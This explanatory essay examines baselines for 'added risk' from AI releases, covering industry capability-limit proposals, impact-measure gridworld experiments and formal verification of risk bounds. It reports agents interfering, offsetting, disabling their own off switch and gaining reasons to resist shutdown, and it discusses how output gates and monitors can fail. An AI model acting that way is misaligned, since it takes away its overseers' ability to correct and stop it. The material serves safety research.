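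OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30, the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there are reasons to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in those safeguards grows and as people's own abilities improve.

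This would produce a series of conditional pauses. A developer would stop at each threshold until it could make its case, and if all the others stopped there too, none would fall behind by waiting. In its undated statement *our principles*, OpenAI similarly expects periods when it works with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before it proceeds.

Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. Different developers could calculate it on the same hidden text and compare the results. But a developer might make a system more capable without changing its perplexity, for example by giving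 it better tools or more time to reason.

The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if an independent body decides when a limit may be loosened. But if the developers decide for themselves, commercial pressure will push them toward trusting their own safeguards, and the criticism will be hard to answer.

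Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has the same concern about Amodei's plan. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the September essay. But he doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leading company can gain from an agreement that preserves everyone's position, so its competitors have less reason to comply. Governments could reduce that problem by setting the terms and applying the same limits to every developer.

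## What research on impact measures found about baselines

A baseline can change what people do as well as what they measure, as in the example of two developers who each expect the other to release. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers studied this effect in small AI agents while looking for ways to stop them from doing needless damage. Their experiments can't show how companies would act, but they do isolate the incentives the baseline creates.

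The agents learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive a numerical reward, and come to prefer whatever earns more of it. The reward usually covers only the task, so an agent that earns points for carrying a box across a room loses nothing by breaking a vase on the way, and no designer can list everything it should leave alone. An impact measure is a general penalty for changing the surroundings more than the task needs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it this form at each step:

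total reward = task reward − β × deviation(current state, baseline state)

A state describes the agent's surroundings at one moment, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the task reward outweighs the penalty, but it will go around a vase if walking through it would save only a moment.

### Three baseline states

In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed comparing the world with one in which the AI never turned on. To make that alternative a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They note that if the signal failed, people would probably try again, so the AI would soon be running in that world too.

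Later researchers mostly replaced "never turned on" with an agent that is present but does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It stays fixed however long the agent runs.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it really did up to the previous step, and then nothing. The comparison restarts from the previous state at every step.

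Suppose a robot starts work at noon in a room with two vases. A cat breaks one at 1 p.m. and the robot breaks the other at 2 p.m. At 3 p.m., the room differs from the starting state by two broken vases and from the inaction baseline by one. It doesn't differ from the stepwise baseline, because both vases were already broken a moment earlier. A stepwise penalty for the broken vase therefore applies only once, at 2 p.m.

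### Measuring the deviation

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which averages the loss over every possible state:

d(s<sub>t</sub>; s′<sub>t</sub>) = (1/|S|) × Σ<sub>s</sub> max(R(s′<sub>t</sub>; s) − R(s<sub>t</sub>; s), 0)

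Here s<sub>t</sub> is the current state, s′<sub>t</sub> is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of possible states. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, each step multiplies R by 0.99. In the undiscounted version, R is 1 for any state the agent is sure to reach, however many steps it takes. Taking the maximum with zero counts losses of reachability and ignores gains.

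For example, with four possible states and no discounting, the penalty is 1/4 if the agent could reach all four from the baseline but can reach only three from its current state. If it can reach only two, the penalty is 1/2, so greater damage leads to a larger penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, a related measure from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalizes an agent for any increase or decrease in its ability to achieve a set of arbitrary goals.

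### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure in gridworlds, simple games played on a board of squares. They trained each agent for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 runs. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that worked best. On their scale, 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 is the bad behavior the game was designed to reveal. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

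| Game | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | Good | 0 | Good |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In the Sushi game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry human, who eats it if it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the human eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With the starting-state baseline, the agent therefore knocked the dish off the belt to keep the human from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, which means preventing changes that would have happened without the agent.

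In the Vase game, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty continues for the rest of the 20-step round. The agent lifted the vase off, earned the points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting, in which an agent undoes the good that its task achieved.

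In both games, the wrong baseline made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. The zeros are the results with the best β found, so tuning didn't help.

In the Box game, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route jams the box into a corner for good. Relative reachability prevented this under all three baselines. The simpler measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, failed under all three because it gives the same penalty whether or not the push traps the box. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a forum post introducing the results, concludes that the baseline causes interference and offsetting, though a good deviation measure can reduce them. It also concludes that no choice of baseline can correct the simpler measure's failure in the Box game.

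The softening can have a drawback. In the Vase game, undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline, because lifting a vase is reversible and closes off no states, which left no penalty to offset. But in a fourth game, the agent could disable its own off switch, and under the inaction baseline it did so when the penalty counted only losses. It left the switch alone when the penalty also counted gains, though such penalties can also discourage useful changes. Separate experiments for the attainable utility paper gave similar results, except for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch game.

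### Effects that arrive later

Stepwise inaction avoided both interference and offsetting, but in its simplest form it misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it lands, the fall is part of the baseline, so the measure never penalizes the agent for the broken vase.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing from that point on. The researcher runs one rollout from the current state, where the vase is falling, and another from the baseline state, where the agent still holds it. The vase breaks only in the first rollout. Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later moment, which misses any difference that appears afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps, with less weight on distant ones.

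Even accurate rollouts can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's username) describes a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once moving, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless the agent stops it. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the collision when it accelerates. From then on the collision is the default outcome, so stopping doesn't cancel that penalty and may add a new one. The inaction baseline, in which the car never moved, still gives the agent a reason to stop.

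Stopping at the light is a kind of offsetting because it undoes the acceleration, and so is closing the front door after leaving for the shops. An agent should undo side effects like these without undoing the result people wanted, but none of the three baselines distinguishes between these two kinds of offsetting. Vika suggests keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact, which would remove its reason to put the vase back.

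*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harm that results from completing the task. Many tasks have no clear finishing point. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes also has a reason to resist shutdown.

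In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) argue that some short-term offsetting is useful, but that reversing changes made long ago could do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

### When doing nothing causes harm

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent with the stepwise baseline might conclude that the least disruptive choice is to take its hands off the wheel. Lindner and colleagues point out that measuring against inaction from the start doesn't always help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car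 was already moving.

Following the road would be a better baseline for driving, but it doesn't apply to other tasks. Lindner and colleagues say experts could design a safe default for each task, though this takes time and isn't always feasible.

A commenter on Vika's post asked whether the baseline should have a value of its own, since it is sometimes a good outcome and sometimes a terrible one. Vika replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is meant to exclude effects the agent did not cause. This is the predictive sense of a baseline, not the moral sense used in the debate about coercion.

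Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that stepwise inaction doesn't match what people mean by "impact". If the baseline is every other driver falling unconscious, they all have a huge impact on you just by continuing to drive. Shah preferred to compare an agent's behavior with what people expected it to do, at least as an account of how people use the word. Krakovna answered that people's expectations also describe an imagined world, and can be vague or contradictory. Shah agreed that such worlds are hard to define and suggested that perhaps no natural baseline exists.

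### A range of possible outcomes

When small disturbances grow, there is no single world that would have followed from doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves apricots instead of biscuits to a fickle voter on the morning of a very close election, so that the voter switches sides and a different candidate wins. The researchers don't think this should count as high impact, since many other trivial events could have had the same effect. They therefore compare the probabilities of different outcomes with and without the AI, using many broad measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

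SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley's test environment, uses a version of this. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a board lives or dies according to how many living neighbors it has, and adds sources that create new cells at random. To measure an agent's side effects at the end of a round, the program replays the board without the agent up to the same moment. It then lets that board keep running and records 1,000 successive states to represent the range of things that could have happened. It also runs the board the agent left behind, records another 1,000 states, and measures how much the average pattern of cells differs between the two sets.

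The method has a margin of error. Two sets of 1,000 states from boards with no agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. The error falls with the square root of the number of states, so halving it takes four times as many states. A side effect smaller than the error could go unnoticed.

Wainwright and Eckersley use this measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it might learn to pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general. They leave open which baseline is best for training, calling the question "very much an unsolved problem".

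### Newer work

Recent papers use the same baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction because this baseline penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. Unlike attainable utility preservation, the paper's method penalizes only changes for the worse.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes attainable utility preservation in the design of an agent meant to accept shutdown, and extends it to agents that can't see everything around them. The single-round version defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is, which works when only the agent can change things. In a world that changes by itself, the same definition would penalize the agent for other people's actions, much as the starting-state baseline does.

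Researchers have also tried a penalty on language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents can grant favors to one another, and some of those favors damage the work of a team that isn't present. Penalizing harmful favors cut the rate of harm in the riskiest cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Harm fell partly because agents granted fewer favors, a mild form of the inaction that earlier researchers worried about.

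### From agents to releases

None of these researchers was studying how companies release AI systems, so the parallels in the table are inferences from their work.

| Baseline for an agent | Nearest baseline for catastrophe risk | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world at a fixed past date | Counts changes that the developer didn't cause |
| Inaction since the start | The expected course of events if the developer had never released anything | Lets earlier benefits pay for later risks |
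| Stepwise inaction | The world just before each release, carried forward without it | Drops the effects of earlier releases |

Measuring a developer against a fixed past date also counts its rivals' systems against it. This gives it a reason to obstruct other people's projects, as the agent did when it kept the human from eating the sushi. Obstruction was bad in that case because the human wanted the meal, but it isn't always bad. Few people would regret it if one developer persuaded another not to release a dangerous system.

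Stepwise inaction corresponds to the moving baseline in the 20-release example, and the red light example has a parallel here too. Suppose a company releases a system with a flaw that attackers will gradually learn to exploit. A good forecast includes that risk at release. After that, the baseline already includes the attacks, so leaving the flaw unrepaired adds no measured risk. A limit that applies only to new releases would never require the company to fix the flaw, but the risk would still count when measured against a world in which the company had released nothing.

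But that longer comparison can also be more lenient. Suppose a company's first system lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1.0 percentage point and its second raises it by 1.5. (These numbers and the ones in the next paragraph are invented.) Compared with a world in which the company never released anything, the two systems together add 0.5 points, which is within a 1-point limit. Compared with the world just before the second release, the second system adds 1.5 points, which exceeds the limit. A regulator who required both comparisons would catch this case and also catch small increases that add up over a company's own releases.

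The driving example applies to systems already in use. Suppose hospitals and network defenders depend on a company's system. The risk of catastrophe is 7% if the company shuts the system down overnight, 6% if it runs it with weak safeguards, and 5% if it runs it with strong ones. Weak safeguards lower the risk by 1 point compared with the shutdown, but raise it by 1 point compared with strong safeguards. An abrupt shutdown is a poor baseline for the same reason that letting go of the wheel is. A fairer no-system baseline would be an orderly withdrawal that gives customers time to find a replacement.

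### Where the analogy fails

Impact penalties like those in the gridworlds don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Relative reachability ignores gains in the agent's options, but options aren't the same as benefits. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of its waste, so it might choose a process that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. A measure of added risk does distinguish increases in risk from decreases, so it gives a company no reason to undo an improvement as the agent did with the vase. Offsetting remains a problem only in a weaker form, where a company uses past improvements to justify new risks.

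Some newer measures also penalize harm specifically, rather than any change. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes an action for the rate at which it harms people compared with a reference action. For instance, surgery on a patient with an early-stage disease can do more harm than a gentler treatment.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the outcome of deploying an agent with the value people would get if nobody deployed it, and calls the agent beneficial if the outcome is better and detrimental if it is worse. To distinguish minor harm, such as a broken vase, from a catastrophe, the paper adds a much lower reference point, the value of a world that bears no relation to what people want. If the first value is 100 and the second is 0 (invented figures), an agent that leaves the world at 95 has undone 5% of what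 people had, and one that leaves it at 20 has undone 80%. A limit on added risk doesn't need this scale, because it counts only outcomes that already qualify as catastrophes.

Prediction was also much easier in the gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of each game to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing, whereas forecasts of catastrophe have to rely on inexact models of the world. Krakovna and colleagues also say the exact form of relative reachability isn't practical in more complex environments, partly because it compares every pair of states. A game with 1,000 states has about a million pairs.

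Nobody in the games reacts to the agent, either. The belt advances one square at a time and the human eats whatever arrives, whereas rival companies may change their plans in response to an AI system. Armstrong and Levinstein's remark that people would just try again is closer to this kind of reaction than any of the experiments, but they left the problem for later work.

A company, unlike an agent in a gridworld, can often choose its own baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in a scheme for insuring the actions of AI agents. The scheme prices each action by comparing it with a default, do-nothing action specified in the contract. The operator can't change the default after seeing the price, so it can't pick the one that makes its agent's action look least harmful.

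## Bounding added risk in a verifier's world model

Suppose a developer wants a proof, rather than an estimate, that releasing its system adds no more than 1 percentage point of catastrophe risk. The verifier has to bound the difference between the probability of catastrophe if the system is released and the probability in a baseline world where it isn't. If the developer goes ahead, that baseline world will exist only in the model, so anything the verifier proves about it depends on what the model's builders assumed.

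Very little remains without such assumptions. Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, asked how large or small the effect of a treatment could be if researchers assume nothing about the outcomes they didn't see. Write P<sub>1</sub> for the risk after release and P<sub>0</sub> for the baseline risk. P<sub>0</sub> could be anything from 0 to 1, so the added risk lies somewhere between P<sub>1</sub> − 1 and P<sub>1</sub>. If P<sub>1</sub> is 6%, the added risk is between −94 and +6 points. The release might have prevented a nearly certain catastrophe, or it might account for the whole 6%. (The percentages in this section are invented unless a named source gives them.)

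An interval of this kind is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so we can't tell from it whether the release raises or lowers the risk. Observing some untreated cases doesn't narrow it. Suppose half of a group of patients take a drug and 30% of them recover, while 20% of the other half recover. If nobody knows why some patients took the drug and others didn't, its effect on the whole group's recovery rate could be anywhere from −45 to +55 points. If the patients had been assigned at random, researchers could estimate the effect at about +10 points, but nobody can randomly assign some worlds to get the release and others to go without it.

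### When absolute risk is enough

The upper end of Manski's interval is still useful. Baseline risk can't be negative, so added risk never exceeds absolute risk. A proof that absolute risk is below 1% would therefore satisfy a 1-percentage-point limit on added risk under all four baselines, or any other. The choice of baseline matters only where developers can't get that proof.

For many hazards, a verifier can't show that absolute risk is below a limit such as 1%. If pandemics and wars already create a 2% risk, the total after release will stay above 1% unless the system prevents some of them. Loss of control is easier to handle because its no-deployment baseline is zero, so the absolute risk equals the added risk.

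When absolute risk is over the limit, the developer needs a lower bound on the baseline risk, which means proving that the world would be dangerous without its system. For example, if it has proved that the risk after release is at most 6%, it can pass a 1-point limit on added risk by proving that the baseline risk is at least 5%.

Safety verification normally errs toward overestimating danger. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, explains that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The post calls this a sound overapproximation, because the model allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. Overestimating danger is cautious in the release world, but in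 the baseline world it makes the added risk look smaller. Suppose the true risks are 6.0% with the release and 4.0% without it. A model that overestimates both might give 7.0% and 6.5%, which would put the added risk at 0.5 percentage points instead of the true 2.0.

### One hypothesis for both worlds

Analysts usually have several models and no way to tell which is right. In this example, the models give very different estimates of how dangerous the world is but nearly the same estimate of how much the release changes that danger.

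| Model | Baseline risk | Risk after release | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points |
| B | 10.0% | 10.3% | 0.3 points |

If the verifier evaluates the release and baseline worlds under the same model, the added risk is at most 0.4 points and the system meets a 1-point limit. If it bounds each world separately, it has to subtract the lowest baseline risk from the highest release risk, which gives 10.3 − 1.0 = 9.3 points. That bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because it combines the release world of model B with the baseline world of model A, a combination that neither model allows.

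Subtracting one worst case from the other is more dangerous. The highest release risk minus the highest baseline risk is 10.3 − 10.0 = 0.3 points, which is less than the 0.4 points added under model A and so isn't an upper bound. If we add a model C, in which the release raises the risk from 2.0% to 5.0%, the two worst cases still differ by 0.3 points, although the added risk under model C is 3.0 points.

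The problem is easy to miss because it doesn't arise with averages. If models A and B are equally likely, the average risk is 5.5% without the release and 5.85% with it, and the difference of 0.35 points equals the average of 0.4 and 0.3. An analyst who needs only an average can therefore estimate the two risks separately. A guarantee requires estimating both risks under the same model, so a developer who needs one can't take the baseline from one forecaster and the release risk from another. Risk models that begin with attackers who lack AI and then adjust each factor already estimate both risks together.

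### Deciding which hypotheses count

A serious analysis would have many more than three hypotheses, some of them far-fetched. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out how cautious a verifier has to be when it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, assuming that one of them is. Relying on what most of the hypotheses predict can go wrong if the true one is in the minority. The highest probability of harm under any of the hypotheses is always a safe upper bound, but a single far-fetched hypothesis can make it very high.

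The verifier can drop theories that have become implausible. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which is its plausibility before any data, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts what happens. The verifier ranks the theories by current weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier never drops the true theory. In that case, the highest harm probability among the remaining theories is always an upper bound on the harm probability under the true theory.

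For example, take four theories.

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 9% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 30% |

The weighted average probability of harm is 0.87%. With α at 0.05, the verifier keeps the first three theories and reports a bound of 4%. But if the true theory's prior weight could have been as low as 1%, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.0005. The verifier then has to keep the fourth theory too, which raises the bound to 30%.

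Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten options with uncertain payoffs, and a payoff above a certain level causes an explosion that kills the agent and ends the game, so seeking high payoffs conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves for each setting. With α close to 0, the verifier rejected almost every move, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few moves and the agent often died. At values in between, the results were similar to those from the plain weighted average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The guarantee therefore required giving up much of the reward, even in a game where the designers could list every hypothesis.

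The theorem bounds the harm from one action, but the same reasoning can bound added risk. As long as the true theory is in the set, the true difference in risk between the two worlds can't exceed the largest difference under any theory in the set. This requires every theory to describe both worlds, and one theory to be right about both. If nobody thought of the true theory, its prior weight is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply. Bengio and colleagues suggest that bounds based on partial explanations might ease this requirement, but they leave that as an open problem.

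### Running both worlds on the same random events

A verifier can sometimes bound the difference between the two probabilities without calculating either, by using coupling, a method mathematicians have long used to compare random processes. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2015) showed in *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling* that an existing logic for computer-checked proofs about pairs of programs contains this method.

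Coupling means running two processes on shared random events. Hsu (2017), in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, explains why this is legitimate. Sharing coin flips doesn't affect whether a claim comparing how often something happens in each process is true, so the person writing the proof can link the processes in whatever way is most convenient. One of Hsu's examples is differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data that compares results from a real database with results from a hypothetical copy without one person's record. Both versions are fully specified, so a proof can cover the copy even if nobody ever makes it.

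For an AI release, imagine simulating ten years with the system and ten years without it, using the same earthquakes, elections and viral mutations in both runs. Catastrophes that occur in both runs cancel out, which leaves:

added risk = P(only in the release run) − P(only in the baseline run)

The added risk is therefore at most the probability that a catastrophe occurs in the release run but not in the baseline run. The tightness of this bound depends on how the runs are coupled. Suppose the risk is 6.0% with release and 5.5% in the baseline. If the runs are independent, the bound is 5.67%, far above the true difference of 0.5 percentage points. If the shared events ensure that every catastrophe in the baseline run also occurs in the release run, the bound is exactly 0.5 points.

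Barthe and colleagues describe two walkers on a line who start an even number of steps apart and move left or right at random. In the proof, the second walker mirrors the first until they meet, then moves with it. Their chances of ending up at any given position therefore differ by at most the probability that they haven't met, which depends only on the first walker's steps. Likewise, if two programs give the same result unless some bad event happens in the first, the chance of any given result differs between them by at most the probability of that event.

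Bounding only the added risk could make an AI release much easier to verify. Suppose a gate checks everything the system produces, and the world with the system can differ from the baseline world only if an unsafe output gets through. If the system produces 1,000 outputs and each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe and passing the gate, the added risk is at most 0.1 percentage points. This bound holds even if the gate's failures tend to occur together. It also holds whether the background risk is 2% or 20%, so nobody has to estimate that risk.

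*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to calculate an upper bound on the probability that an AI agent violates a security policy over a series of steps. The method doesn't assume that errors are independent. That matters because two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only 0.01% if their errors were independent, but could miss 1% if both missed the same attacks. The method added little delay in tests with agents that use command lines and other software tools.

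However, a violated security policy is far from a catastrophe, and 1,000 outputs is very few. At a million outputs a day, a one-in-a-million failure rate gives a bound of 100% after one day. To keep the bound at 1 percentage point for ten years, the failure rate would have to be about one in 365 billion. The argument also works only if outputs the gate correctly passes can't contribute to a catastrophe, but an attacker might combine many harmless answers into a dangerous plan.

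### When rivals react to the system's existence

The coupling argument fails if people respond to the system itself and not just to its outputs. If a rival speeds up after the system is announced, the two worlds diverge before the gate has any output to check. In the earlier example of rivals who react, their faster progress accounted for 0.9 points of added risk, and even a perfect gate would have prevented none of it.

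Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar problem with self-driving cars. A low failure rate estimated from a million safe miles could stop being valid if human drivers get used to the cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

The verifier can count the rivals' reaction as a second way for the worlds to diverge. If rivals have a 40% chance of reacting, the simplest bound is 0.1 + 40 = 40.1 points, which is worthless. A better bound multiplies the 40% by the most that a reaction could add to the risk. If that is 0.9 points, the bound becomes 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46 points, and the system passes a 1-point limit. But more than three-quarters of this bound comes from a forecast about rivals, which the verifier could not confirm by analyzing the system's code or its gate.

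### What the model has to describe

Each baseline requires the model to cover different decisions.

| Baseline | What the model must include | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|
| No deployment | Today's threats with AI held at an earlier level | How far newer AI has changed other technology |
| Status quo | Other developers' releases if this system is withheld | Whether those releases depend on this one |
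| Competitor | The rival's system, safeguards and users | How many attackers would switch or use both systems |
| Coordinated pause | Compliance by companies and governments, and what happens when the pause ends | The chance of a collapse and the race that might follow |

The gate argument suits the status quo baseline best, because in that comparison only one developer's decision changes at the start. The no-deployment and pause baselines also change what other developers do, so the two worlds diverge no matter how well the gate works.

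Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts fully audit models of cause and effect, and at level 4 someone formally verifies that the model agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model and instead requires the system to meet its specification in every possible world.

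Level 5 works poorly for added risk. In some of the possible worlds the baseline is perfectly safe, so the tightest bound on added risk that holds in all of them is the absolute risk, as in Manski's interval. A tighter bound requires ruling out some of the possible baselines, but the rivals and governments in the table are difficult to model at the higher levels. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a single system may combine rigorous models of its machinery with weaker models of society.

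They suggest modeling human behavior with nondeterminism, which means listing what people might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whatever people choose. Suppose rivals can move fast or slowly, with the following results.

| Rivals' speed | Risk if withheld | Risk if released |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| Slow | 4.6% | 5.1% |

If rivals move at the same speed with and without the release, the added risk is 0.5 points whichever speed they choose. If the release could make slow rivals fast, the worst case is 6.0 − 4.6 = 1.4 points. Because the model treats rivals' speed as nondeterministic, its builders don't have to predict that speed, but they still have to decide whether rivals could react to the release.

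If the world model allows the pause either to hold or to collapse, the worst case for added risk relative to the pause baseline is the one in which the pause holds, because that makes the baseline safest. In the earlier example, the release would count as adding 3.0 points even if the pause had only a small chance of success. Supporters of release could reasonably object to a test that always assumes the pause succeeds, but a fairer test would need a probability that the pause holds, which no proof can supply.

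### Errors over time

A model's predictions also become less reliable further into the future. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee that holds in the model for *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 0.1% chance of error each month, a ten-year guarantee has only about an 89% chance of holding. Keeping the chance of error below 1% over the ten years would require a monthly chance of about 0.008%.

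They therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before each renewal. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that even guarantees that cover a very short time can be useful if a simpler backup system is ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still restore safety after the next step or two.

This works well for a machine that an operator can switch off. A developer can also withdraw a system that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model people have downloaded or undo what rivals have learned from it. Frequent renewal also brings back the moving baseline, in which each approval starts from the risk that earlier ones left behind. A regulator could prevent this by dividing a ten-year allowance of 1 point among the renewals, which would leave about 0.008 points for each month.

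### What data after release can correct

A runtime monitor compares events with the model's predictions and raises an alarm when they differ. After release, it can reveal that there are more attackers than expected or that the gate fails more often, but it can't show that the model was wrong about what rivals would have done without the release.

Some observations, such as better data on how diseases spread or how much laboratory equipment costs, would improve the models of both worlds being compared. But added risk depends on the parts that differ between the worlds, and those are harder to correct.

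Bengio and colleagues describe a problem with the same structure. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether a sensor records harm. While the sensor works, their predictions are identical, so data can't change their relative weights. The same is true of two theories that agree about what happens after release but disagree about the baseline. Suppose the risk after release is 6.0% under both theories, but the baseline is 5.5% under one and 4.6% under the other, in which rivals react. If their initial weights are 60% and 40%, ten years of observations that both theories predict equally well will leave those weights unchanged.

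Their result for independent, repeated observations shows that the true theory eventually outweighs all the others, but only if no two theories make the same predictions about the data. Theories that differ only about the baseline do make the same predictions, so they violate this condition. The version with the threshold α still applies because it keeps all of these theories, so the bound can stay wide forever. Evidence from before the release could help if the theories disagree about it. A rival's internal plans, for instance, might show whether it was waiting to see what the developer did.

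Newer proposals have the same limit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings in a form that a verifier can analyze, and correct it as they act. This could make models of the release world much better, but the agents can't learn about the baseline world this way because they never act in it.

### Critics of formal guarantees

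In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only errors in the program. By one analysis Dickson cites, software and programming failures account for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

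Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, researchers would have to simulate a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that safety doesn't require such precision. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require a simulated body. The answer is good in principle, although the post acknowledges that the full system it describes is beyond current abilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is far more pessimistic, saying in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verifying the safety of DNA in this way would take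 something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Hatfield-Dodds's broader objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Defenders point out that a model at least makes its assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee when those assumptions are doubtful.

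Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. Even if that is right, the first system able to build such a model may be the one whose release is in question. Dickson similarly expects AI to help with modeling only when it is too late. The argument also doesn't cover misuse, in which human attackers supply much of the planning.

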